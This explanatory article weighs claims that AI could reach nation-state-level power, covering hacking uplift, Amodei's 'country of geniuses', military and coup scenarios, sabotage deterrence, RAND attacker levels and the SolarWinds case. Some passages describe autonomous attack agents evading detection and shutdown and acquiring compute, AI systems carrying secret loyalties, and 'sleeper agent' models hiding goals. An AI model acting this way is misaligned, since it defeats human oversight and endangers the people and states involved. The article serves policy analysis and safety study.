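# Could AI systems reach nation-state-level capability, and how can such claims be assessed?

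## What "nation-state-level" AI means

In writing about artificial intelligence, nation-state-level capability is the ability to achieve what a capable state, or a named agency of one, can achieve in a stated field. The field is usually hacking, though some states also do codebreaking, weapons research and propaganda at a level few others reach. The term comes from computer security, where a "nation-state actor" is a hacking group that works for a government and can draw on its money, staff and patience. AI developers, security firms and journalists have since applied it to several different claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on another.

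Two uses from 2026 show how widely the meaning varies. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column applied the label "AI with nation-state power" to a passage in Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, though the passage doesn't contain the words "nation-state". Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The passage asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027 as a "country of geniuses".

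By September the phrase meant something much smaller than a country of geniuses. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* appeared on the 9th, and *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) followed a day later, covering a report on the misuse of Claude. Both articles are about present-day hackers who work alone or in small gangs, using AI tools they bought, stole or downloaded.

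Claims of this kind also tend to get stronger between the original and the headline. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the report that Riley covered, Anthropic wrote that AI had collapsed the "labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. CyberScoop reported this as AI removing the skill advantage of state hackers, which is a stronger claim, since money can buy labour and tools. Riley's article notes that none of the intrusions relied on a novel technique. The text of SecurityWeek's article claims only that attackers worked at a scale more typical of state-backed groups. Fortune also overstated Amodei's claim. Its headline for Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, included the line "Every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners". Amodei does think there is a very strong chance of such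 systems within a few years, but the 50 million figure is his hypothetical.

### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers, which developers adjust by running the program on huge amounts of text and other data. Most of the models at issue are large language models, such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT series. They read and write text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Compute is the computing work needed to train or run a model or, loosely, the chips that do it. The supply of compute limits how many copies of a model can run at once.

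A model by itself only produces answers. An agent is a model that someone has connected to software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and set to pursue a goal over many steps. It takes an action, reads the result and picks the next one, until it finishes or gets stuck. When people say that AI "carried out" a cyberattack, they nearly always mean that an agent did.

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the maker never intended. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that turns the vulnerability into access. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. According to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*, zero-days have typically been rare and expensive because finding and exploiting them took scarce talent. Commentators therefore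 often treat a stock of zero-days as the mark of a state, but it is an imperfect mark because companies exploit them too. The Atlantic Council also reports that in 2025 commercial spyware vendors topped Google's list of groups exploiting zero-days, ahead of states such as China.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on the same work. Results can also be expressed as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours. The model may need only minutes for those tasks, and its time horizon doesn't measure how long it can keep running.

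Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Anthropic uses the term for how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without, and looks at speed, scale and depth. This breakdown is useful because AI might multiply the number of victims without changing how difficult each break-in is.

### Three claims

A matching claim is that an AI system can do by itself what a state agency does in one field. For example, the claim that a system matches the US National Security Agency (NSA) at hacking is true if the system, given a target and no further help, can gain the access that the agency's own operators would, about as often and against equally strong defences. A run that succeeded only because a human expert helped the system through the hard step would count against the claim.

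Most claims of nation-state-level capability concern Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, repeats Anthropic's account that Mythos found thousands of zero-days in tests, including one in a line of code that had passed five million earlier tests. *The Myths of Mythos*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, is less alarmed, arguing that the major signals-intelligence states, which intercept communications on a large scale, have "likely had similar capabilities for years". If so, Mythos matches part of what those states' agencies do. But agencies do not publish their stocks of exploits, so the comparison relies on a guess about what they have. Finding flaws is also only one step in an operation, since the operators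 still have to get in unnoticed, stay in, and make sense of what they take.

Showing that AI matches a state's capability in one field does not show that it does so in another. On 2 December 2026, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* on a joint statement by the NSA and two other US government bodies. According to the statement, AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, though these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Because codebreaking is central to the NSA's work, some readers will probably take the news as a claim that AI matches the agency. But reading an adversary's messages takes much more than finding a weakness in a cipher, since an agency must first intercept them.

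An uplift claim is the claim that AI lets a person or small group do what once took a state's resources. Testing it requires comparing how similar people do on the same task with and without AI. A lone hacker's success with AI is weak evidence, because that hacker may already have been skilled. If beginners with AI got no further than beginners without it, in a trial on the kind of operation that used to need a state, that would cast serious doubt on the claim.

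Who gains capability from AI is in dispute. News Anyway's *AI-Powered Script Kiddies Now Match State-Sponsored Hackers, Unit 42 Warns* (2026) quotes Sherrod DeGrippo of Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, telling a briefing that AI gives socially motivated groups "the same tooling and sophistication as a state-sponsored group". Script kiddies are hackers who run tools that other people wrote. The reported evidence includes an internal test in which Unit 42 did one to two years' worth of penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts) in three weeks. That saved a striking amount of labour, but the testers were Unit 42's own professionals, so the test is weak evidence about beginners. The briefing also presented findings from a defence service that the firm sells.

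*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reaches the opposite conclusion. AI-written attack code often contains significant errors that less skilled users frequently miss, so attackers of middling skill gain the most. That judgement rests partly on cheap criminal tools, one sold for as little as $300, and may not hold for the best models. An Anthropic study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 suggests that the finding is already weakening. In that study, orchestration, roughly how well a user organises AI to carry an operation through its many stages, had replaced technical skill as the difference between low-risk and high-risk actors. Orchestration is also a skill that some users lack.

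The words "once took" also matter, because they set the comparison in the past. States can use the same AI, and CEPA expects the main cyber opponents of the United States to use tools like Mythos to increase the volume and scope of their activity. A lone operator could therefore match a state team from a few years ago and still be as far behind today's state teams as ever.

A writer can easily move from matching to uplift within a few lines. CFR first observes that only highly specialised experts used to be able to find zero-days, which concerns what Mythos can do. It then observes that Anthropic engineers "with no formal security training" could get such results by asking for them, which concerns what Mythos does for its users. Either could be true without the other. If a developer keeps a very capable system to itself, the system may match an agency but give outsiders no uplift. A much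 weaker model may give a great deal of uplift by speeding up phishing and sorting stolen files, even though it doesn't match any agency.

The broader, whole-state claim is that a large population of AI systems could rival a state across most fields. Amodei's essay, a prominent statement of this claim, describes "powerful AI" that is better than top experts in most fields, can act alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He imagines the copies dividing their effort among software, cyber operations, research on physical technologies, relationship building and statecraft. For the claim to be true, they would need expert skill in nearly all of those areas, and a million copies would have to get far more done than a thousand. It would count against the claim if a developer put ten times as many agents on the design of a new engine and the work took just as long because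 every step waited on a workshop. Amodei partly allows for this in his definition, granting that the response time of the physical world may limit the systems. The September hacking cases provide little evidence on this claim, and a reader could accept all of them and still think that such a population of systems is decades away.

### Capability, will and power

All of these claims are about capability, which is what a system, or a person using it, can achieve if they try. Capability is separate from intent, which in hacking has normally come from a person. In the operations that Anthropic disrupted, humans still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. News Anyway reports that DeGrippo worries about people with a grudge against a former employer, who now have the tools to act on it. Such people already had a motive, so in their case a gain in capability leads fairly directly to harm.

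When a claim compares AI to a whole state, the intent to use the capability might belong to the AI systems themselves. Amodei writes that his imagined country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if for some reason it chose to, and he calls the "if it chose to" part the key question. He separately considers a country that follows instructions, which terrorists might use like mercenaries, and one that a dictator or a company built and controls. The capability could be identical in all three cases, but the danger would come from different sources. A test in which a model breaks into a network on request therefore cannot show whether it would ever do so unasked, and a model that refuses to help with an attack may still have the skill.

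Capability is different from power, which is the ability to make others do or accept what they would otherwise resist. An attacker capable of copying a defence ministry's mailboxes still needs analysts to read them, commanders who believe the analysts, and forces to command before the emails can help win a battle or change a policy. RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), an article for Foreign Affairs, argues that leading in AI is "essential but insufficient" for the United States. Washington must also build a "conversion machine", the institutional capacity to assess breakthroughs and put new security capabilities into use before rivals do. If a government with the NSA and the Pentagon still has to build that capacity, a gang with stolen passwords to an AI service is unlikely to have it.

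A state also has things that skill does not supply. The Montevideo Convention of 1933, a standard reference in international law, lists a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Most states also have courts, tax collectors, police and an army. State hackers are sheltered from arrest by borders, their salaries let them spend years on one target, and their government can follow an intrusion with a threat backed by force. CEPA estimates that thousands, if not tens of thousands, of hackers work for the main US opponents. A lone operator with equally good tools matches state hackers only in that respect. "Nation-state-level" is therefore a fair description of skill or output in a stated field if the evidence supports it, but the "nation-state power" in Axios's label is a much larger claim.

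### The order of assessment

Such a claim can be assessed in steps. An assessor first states the claim, including the field and whether it concerns matching, uplift or a whole state, and then chooses the agency or level of attacker to compare the system with. The next step is to read both the tests and the real cases, since a system can do well in a laboratory and badly against live defenders. The assessor also checks fields besides the one in the headline, and considers how many copies could run, how well they would work together, and whether deployment would turn their capability into power. Estimating the date comes last, because a forecast means little until the claim has a definite threshold.

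## The argument that AI could match a capable state

People who make the whole-state claim rarely write it out step by step, but the same five premises recur in their work.

1. Skill: AI systems will exceed top human experts in most fields.
2. Autonomy: they will act alone for long periods, on tasks that take a person days or weeks.
3. Numbers: their owners will be able to run millions of copies at once.
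4. Speed: each copy will work faster than a person.
5. Power: skill on that scale will yield enough military, economic and political power to rival or overwhelm a state.

Skill, autonomy, numbers and speed together describe a workforce. A million copies working at ten times human speed could at best do the work of ten million people. Autonomy matters because if a person has to check each copy's work every hour, the supply of checkers limits the size of the workforce. The power premise is about how states gain and lose power, so someone could accept everything about the workforce and still reject it.

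### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei set out the workforce half of the argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he defined "powerful AI", and he repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a model that probably resembles today's large language models in form. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. It has every interface that a person working remotely has, including video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable humans. Given a task that takes hours, days or weeks, it works on its own as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The chips that trained it can run millions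 of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, with some specially trained for particular jobs.

The definition requires all of this at once. A model that wrote excellent software but could not work coherently on a laboratory project for more than two days would not meet it, however many copies ran.

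In January 2026 Amodei applied the definition to national security. He asked readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a country of 50 million geniuses appears, able to take ten cognitive actions for every one that anybody else takes. The adviser would want to know what the new country intends, and whether it could dominate the world through better weapons, hacking, influence operations or manufacturing. If it merely follows instructions, the adviser has to worry about who gives them. Even if the country is peaceful, it might put masses of people elsewhere out of work, and its inventions could unintentionally destabilise societies. Amodei thinks a competent official would call this "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

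The thought experiment is persuasive partly because it begins with the 50 million geniuses already in existence, so the adviser has no reason to ask whether anyone could build them. Calling them a "country" also assumes much of the power premise without argument, since a real country of 50 million people would have land, factories and probably an army. Amodei grants that the analogy is imperfect, but his reason is that the geniuses' motives might range from obedient to alien. Later in the essay, when he ranks who might misuse powerful AI, he says the main thing AI companies lack is "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". That is a large gap, and it is why he worries more about governments that get hold of such systems than about the companies that make them.

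Amodei stated the power premise most directly in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, where he wrote that AI on this level would probably be the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. This time he imagined 100 million geniuses and assigned 10 million of them to each of several jobs, including military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence analysis. Some of those jobs also need factories. In his view, a nation with powerful AI facing one without it, or even one three years behind, could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. The figure of 100 million is again an illustration, and how many copies the available chips could run is a separate calculation.

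### The military version

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that whoever leads on superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than the smartest people, will have a decisive military advantage. In his account, a state with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade if put to work on weapons. Once they had also solved robotics, factories would multiply and the economy might grow by tens of percent a year. The leading state would then have better weapons than its rivals and far more of them.

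Aschenbrenner's historical model is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the US-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, against an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided munitions, night sights and early stealth aircraft, and he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

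That comparison depends on how much faster military technology advances. If it advances ten times as fast as usual, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, which is about the gap he sees between the two armies. If it advances only twice as fast, a three-year lead equals six years of ordinary progress, and victory is much less certain. Amodei's comparison to swordsmen implies a gap of perhaps five centuries from a three-year lag. Taken literally, the two comparisons differ more than tenfold, so neither should be treated as a measurement.

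Aschenbrenner also claims that the advantage would probably be enough to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before it could use them. Better sensors might locate the quietest submarines, drones the size of mice might sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming warhead. He thinks a lead of only months might be enough if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction could slow this down.

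In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then running the data company Scale AI, distinguish two advantages that AI could give a state. A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance by using a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure all at once. A state with a strategic monopoly would upset the nuclear balance itself and be able to impose its will on its rivals. Progress in AI hacking bears on subnuclear dominance, but it does little to show that anyone could find a rival's nuclear-armed submarines.

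The same paper argues that AI agents turn capital into labour, so a nation's power may come to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. It also describes how one state might pull ahead through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. Its example is an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. The paper notes that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Taken at face value, the example uses the labour of a million human researchers to achieve a tenfold gain, so it allows for a lot of waste and waiting.

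A group could also gain the power of a state by seizing an existing one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders. AI that could replace those people would remove this check on their power. Such AI might be openly loyal to one leader, or its developers might give it a hidden loyalty that each generation of systems builds into the next. A few executives or officials might also keep the best systems for themselves and use them for weapons design, political strategy, persuasion and hacking.

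Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI:

- a chain of command that makes the systems obey one person even when the order is illegal;
- a secret loyalty that survives the army's checks;
- hacking of systems that the army has already deployed;
- the rapid and secret construction of a private force.

In one scenario, a government tries to break up a fully automated company, and the company's chief executive orders his robots to secretly build an army of tiny drones. Only a secret build-up like this could work against armed forces that had not already given AI control of their weapons.

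The coup version of the argument needs a weaker power premise, because plotters don't have to defeat a whole state. They only have to overpower the forces that would resist them in the capital at the time, and Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. Amodei makes a related historical point, citing the East India Company as a company that took on some of the character of a state. Forethought says explicitly, though, that AI would have to be far more capable than today's to raise the risk of coups notably.

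| Premise | Amodei | Aschenbrenner | Hendrycks and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Much smarter than the smartest human scientists | Vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks | Better than top experts in fields that matter for seizing power |
| Autonomy | Tasks of hours, days or weeks | Research day and night | AI research with no people involved | Able to replace soldiers and most workers |
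| Numbers | Millions of copies | Billions | 10,000, in an illustration | Millions or billions by 2030 |
| Speed | 10 to 100 times human speed | A century of military progress in under a decade | 100 times human pace | A month's or even a year's thinking in a day |
| Power | A fairly good shot at taking over the world | Complete dominance over states without it | Strategic monopoly, unless rivals sabotage the project | Control of an existing state by a few people |

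The number of AI copies in the four accounts ranges from ten thousand to billions, partly because Hendrycks and colleagues describe a research team while the others describe a whole workforce. All four accounts still end with somebody in control of one or more states. The conclusion therefore seems to depend less on the number of copies than on the power premise, which critics have also focused on.

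### Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

Technology matters in war, but states fight most of their wars for limited aims and with a fraction of their resources. The United States was better equipped than the Taliban in every respect and could have committed far more force, yet it left Afghanistan in 2021, after twenty years, with the Taliban back in government. Critics of the military argument, several drawing on the study of international relations, conclude that political will often decides how such wars end and that better weapons do not supply it. Aschenbrenner's own example, the 1991 war with Iraq, partly supports them, because the coalition stopped once it had freed Kuwait and Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another twelve years.

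One answer is that AI would make political will less scarce. Aschenbrenner expects a state with a two-year lead to be able to destroy a rival's forces without significant casualties of its own, and voters tolerate a war for longer when fewer of their soldiers die. Amodei describes tools that would also make it easier to hold a country afterwards. Armed drones could follow every citizen, systems that read all communications could detect dissent before it spread, and AI companions could spend years shaping what people believe. An occupier with all three would need few soldiers and little patience from voters at home. This answer is coherent, but it requires billions of working machines spread across a hostile country, which is far more than a data centre full of talented AI systems.

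A second objection is that rivals would keep advancing. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet in that time the Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe, blockaded Berlin and built a bomb. Aschenbrenner himself gives strong reasons to doubt that an American lead would last. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor in 2024 that China could steal the key algorithms or a finished model. He also noted that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. If he was right about either, a rival might have a comparable system within months. He concludes that the laboratories must be secured to preserve the lead, but the decisive advantage then depends on a security effort that had not yet happened when he wrote.

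Proponents' best reply is that a lead in AI may grow in a way that a lead in bombs did not, because a bomb doesn't help design the next bomb. Amodei fears that each generation of AI could build its successor, making the leader very hard to catch. He accepts that countries could counter drones with drones and hacking with better defences, but he thinks these defences will work only for a country whose own AI is comparably powerful. He adds that even a stable balance between several AI powers would leave each of them free to repress its own people.

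He admits that nuclear weapons are harder for his argument to account for. He suggests that powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear systems, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He also suggests that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never produce a clear moment when a nuclear response made sense. He concedes that none of this may be feasible, but says the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. This gives governments a good reason to prepare, but much less reason to believe that AI would defeat a nuclear deterrent.

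The evidence for the predicted dates is even weaker. Amodei's case for powerful AI within a few years relies on scaling laws, the observation that models get predictably better as developers add computing power and training. He extends this trend from the skills that researchers measure to essentially everything people do, and he adds a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. A decade of data supports the trend, but much less supports extending it to unmeasured skills, and the feedback loop is hard to judge from outside. Axios reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, but programming is only part of AI research, and faster programming helps little when a team has to wait for chips. Amodei writes that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines. The rest of the argument does not depend on the date, however, since someone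 who expects such systems in 2045 has to consider the same five premises.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues turn the objection about rivals into a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to strike first because the other could still destroy it. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival trying to gain a strategic monopoly sabotages the rival's AI project before it succeeds, and because everyone expects this, nobody tries. Other states have a motive to interfere whether or not the rival can control a superintelligence, because control would let it dominate them and loss of control would endanger everyone.

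The means form an escalation ladder:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and get into its staff's devices.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly spoil the training of a model, so that it performs poorly when finished.
3. Open cyberattacks hit the data centre's cooling or its power supply.
4. Missiles strike the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The paper argues that defence is impractical, mostly because of the location and cost of data centres. Large ones stand above ground, where nobody can currently protect them from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Training a large model is also unpredictable even without interference, so a victim might mistake covert sabotage for bad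 luck. The paper concludes that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not they recognise it.

The historical evidence for this idea is mixed. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear plant, shows that states will sabotage a programme they fear. But the paper also notes that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and lived with both rivals' arsenals. Leaders who think an AI project is dangerous may also hold back, especially if they are unsure how close it is to success.

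*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, examines that uncertainty. It argues that spies and satellites can track chips, data centres and computing power, but progress may come from new algorithms that leave little trace. Its example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost much less to develop than its American competitors and surprised senior officials in Washington. Progress may also come in bursts too short to detect and respond to, and spies would have to monitor many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. This spying can itself start a crisis, partly because an agent who can monitor a rival's research can usually steal it too.

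Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress would be dangerous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, and recommend an attack. Or they might miss a new model design and discover it too late to respond. The author fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack on thin evidence and so decides to attack first.

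Given this objection, MAIM is least dependable if a short lead would be decisive, which is the case it is most meant to prevent. A lead of months matters only if AI improves extremely fast, and then rivals have very little time to notice and act. If progress is slow enough for spies to follow, rivals also have longer to catch up by ordinary means.

The paper offers the beginnings of an answer. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies would take no more than a zero-day in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program. They also argue that states need not rely on spies alone, because the threat of sabotage gives them leverage to demand inspections. AI inspectors might one day examine a rival's code on site and protect its secrets by reporting only whether the project was keeping to its declared limits. Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative, and AI Frontiers'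 commentator replies that such tools may not exist until the critical thresholds have passed. In the short run, the milder steps on the escalation ladder are probably more reassuring, since spoiling a training run by mistake would do far less harm than a mistaken missile strike. Even so, the commentator regards MAIM as a necessary starting point and wants states to track more indicators and agree on clear thresholds for action.

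MAIM also conflicts with what other proponents of the whole-state argument recommend. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to keep a healthy lead, and Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. If such a coalition looked likely to gain a strategic monopoly, then under MAIM, rivals would be expected to disable its project. MAIM would also do little to prevent a coup, because a foreign government watching a data centre can't easily tell whom the systems inside obey. Forethought relies instead on domestic safeguards, such as audits for secret loyalties, military AI from several independent suppliers, and a rule that no one person may direct enough of it to stage a coup.

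### What evidence can test now

Researchers can already test the skill premise one field at a time, by giving AI systems and human experts the same work. The premise covers "most fields", so strong results in one are not enough to establish it. Amodei wrote in June that Claude Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of national strategic consequence, but Mythos is good evidence only about hacking, not about weapons engineering or diplomacy.

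Analysts can also test autonomy by measuring time horizons and examining records of what agents do when they work unsupervised. Such tests get more expensive as the tasks lengthen, because testers have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on the same tasks for comparison. Analysts can check the premise about numbers by counting chips and estimating how much computing each copy needs. Speed is easy to measure on a single task but much harder on a whole project, where an agent may finish its analysis in minutes and then wait a month for a laboratory result.

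The power premise remains largely conjecture, since no state has ever had such a workforce, but parts of it can be tested. A defence programme that used AI to finish in one year what had previously taken ten, including testing and production, would support the tenfold speed-up that Aschenbrenner's comparison needs. If a programme designed a weapon in a week but still took the usual decade to build it, that would be evidence against that speed-up. On coups, Forethought points to laboratory demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Those experiments make secret loyalty a realistic worry, though nobody has shown that such a model could get through an army's vetting. The claim that AI could expose submarines is harder to check, because it depends on the physics of the sea as much as on the AI's skill, and the navies best placed to test it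 keep their findings secret.

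## Choosing what to compare the AI with

Countries differ enormously in their hacking ability. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND's study of how to protect AI systems from theft, cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. It also cites a remark by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Effort also varies within a country, since an agency may assign a small team to a routine target and hundreds of people to a prized one. Anyone assessing whether AI is "as good as a state" therefore needs to specify which state and how much effort it is putting into the operation.

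The right comparison depends on the claim. A claim that an AI matches an attacker requires one fixed level of attacker to compare it with. A claim that AI makes a person more capable requires two levels, the person's level without AI and their level with it. A claim that an AI matches a whole state requires some measure of national power, because no hacking team can stand in for a country's economy or army.

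### RAND's levels of attacker

RAND sorts hacking operations into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and access each operation has. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on protecting research secrets, uses the same definitions.

| Level | Staff | Time | Budget | Access | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
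| OC1 | One person with some professional security skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists, or better hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, but no way into the target | Individual professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, but no way into the target; or an insider with access and few resources | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
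| OC4 | 100 people, some of them skilled in spying or physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | As OC4, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, on their few top priorities |

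The staff and budget figures describe an equivalent human team. An AI system might do OC3 work in a weekend for a few thousand dollars, so the assessor has to compare its results with what ten professionals would have achieved in several months. Each level includes the capacities of the levels below it. The typical attackers are only examples, so a gang that ran an OC4-sized operation would count as OC4.

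"Nation-state-level" could mean either OC4 or OC5. An OC4 operation takes about 100 person-years of work, while an OC5 operation takes at least 2,000 and has a budget up to 100 times as large. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. If a claim doesn't name a level, OC4 is a reasonable minimum standard.

Skill alone does not give an AI system a state's legal cover or telephone taps, so by itself it could match at most the remote, technical part of an OC4 operation. That part excludes human spying, which the experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently named as their highest-priority threat.

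A successful break-in doesn't by itself show the attacker's level either. Those experts judged several methods feasible even at OC1, including using exposed passwords and tricking staff, because these rely on the defender's mistakes. RAND's earlier study listed 38 methods and found that eight were probably infeasible for attackers below OC4. An AI agent's success with one of those eight would be much stronger evidence of state-level skill than a break-in using a leaked password.

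RAND's experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels, so the scale is least certain at the levels most relevant to this question. The budgets can also be misleading, because a state may use tools and equipment it has already paid for. Developing a way to break into the Chrome browser might cost $500,000, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little. The $10 million budget for an OC4 operation comes to just $100,000 per person, which makes sense only if the state has already paid for much of the equipment.

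### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

RAND wrote its scale for human attackers. In March 2026, Ee, Rosen and colleagues, in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, proposed a category for AI itself, which they abbreviate to HACCA and think may be feasible by about 2028 to 2030. A HACCA could plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks to months without continuous human oversight. It would need two sets of capabilities: offensive cyber capabilities to get into networks and stay there unnoticed, and operational capabilities to keep the campaign itself running. The report groups the running of a campaign into five core tactics:

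- establishing and maintaining infrastructure;
- coordination, command and control;
- acquiring computing power and money;
- evading detection and shutdown;
- adapting and improving its own capabilities.

The minimum standard for a HACCA is OC3. Ee and colleagues chose it because they think attacks at that level become strategic campaigns, such as the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline. A system could therefore qualify as a HACCA by matching a good criminal gang, while still being much less capable than an intelligence agency. Journalists who treat "HACCA" and "nation-state-level" as equivalent will overstate what such a system can do.

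The HACCA definition requires more independence than a claim that an AI system matches a state's hackers. A government hacker usually has colleagues who rent the servers and pay the bills. An AI system that could break into networks as well as the NSA's operators, but could not arrange its own servers, would match them at the work they do without being a HACCA. The definition is therefore most useful to someone who worries that an AI system might keep running after its owners lose control of it. RAND's scale is better for comparing an AI system with a state's hackers.

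### SolarWinds as a reference case

The SolarWinds operation shows how hard it can be to place an attacker on the scale. In 2019 and 2020, hackers whom American officials linked to Russia broke into SolarWinds, whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. They altered the process that turns the company's source code into a finished product, so SolarWinds sent their backdoor to customers in a routine update.

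The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) supplies most of the public timeline of the SolarWinds attack. Kevin Mandia, head of the security firm FireEye, testified that the attackers did a dry run with harmless code in October 2019 and had released the real implant by March 2020. Nobody found it until December, when FireEye traced its own breach to a SolarWinds server after putting almost 100 people on the investigation. SolarWinds' chief executive estimates in NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* that 18,000 customers may have downloaded the code, though the attackers broke into far fewer. The committee's chairman said the attackers targeted more than 100 companies and agencies for spying.

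The operation lasted 14 months from the dry run to discovery. It must have started before the dry run, because the attackers had to get into SolarWinds before they could test anything there. Mandia described the operation as part of a "multi-decade campaign" by the same group, and counting from the start of that campaign gives a much larger figure.

Estimates of the staff vary even more. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, put the number of engineers at "certainly more than 1,000" in a television interview that SiliconANGLE (2021) reported. Nine days later he told the Senate it was "at least a thousand very skilled, capable engineers", according to Defense One's *Tech exec to Congress* (2021). Microsoft inferred the figure by analysing the engineering steps it could see and asking its own engineers how many people the work would have taken. Smith did not claim inside knowledge of the Russian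 team.

Errata Security (2021), a blog by a veteran hacker, argues that the true number was probably below 100, because Microsoft's engineers estimated the effort needed to reproduce the attack, which is about ten times the effort of creating it. It gives two reasons for the difference. A company has to write software to a specification, while hackers write whatever works. The attackers could also try many targets and continue with whichever they could break into, while anyone reproducing the attack would have to succeed at the same points. The blog contrasts this with Stuxnet, whose makers had one narrow target and could not rely on luck in the same way.

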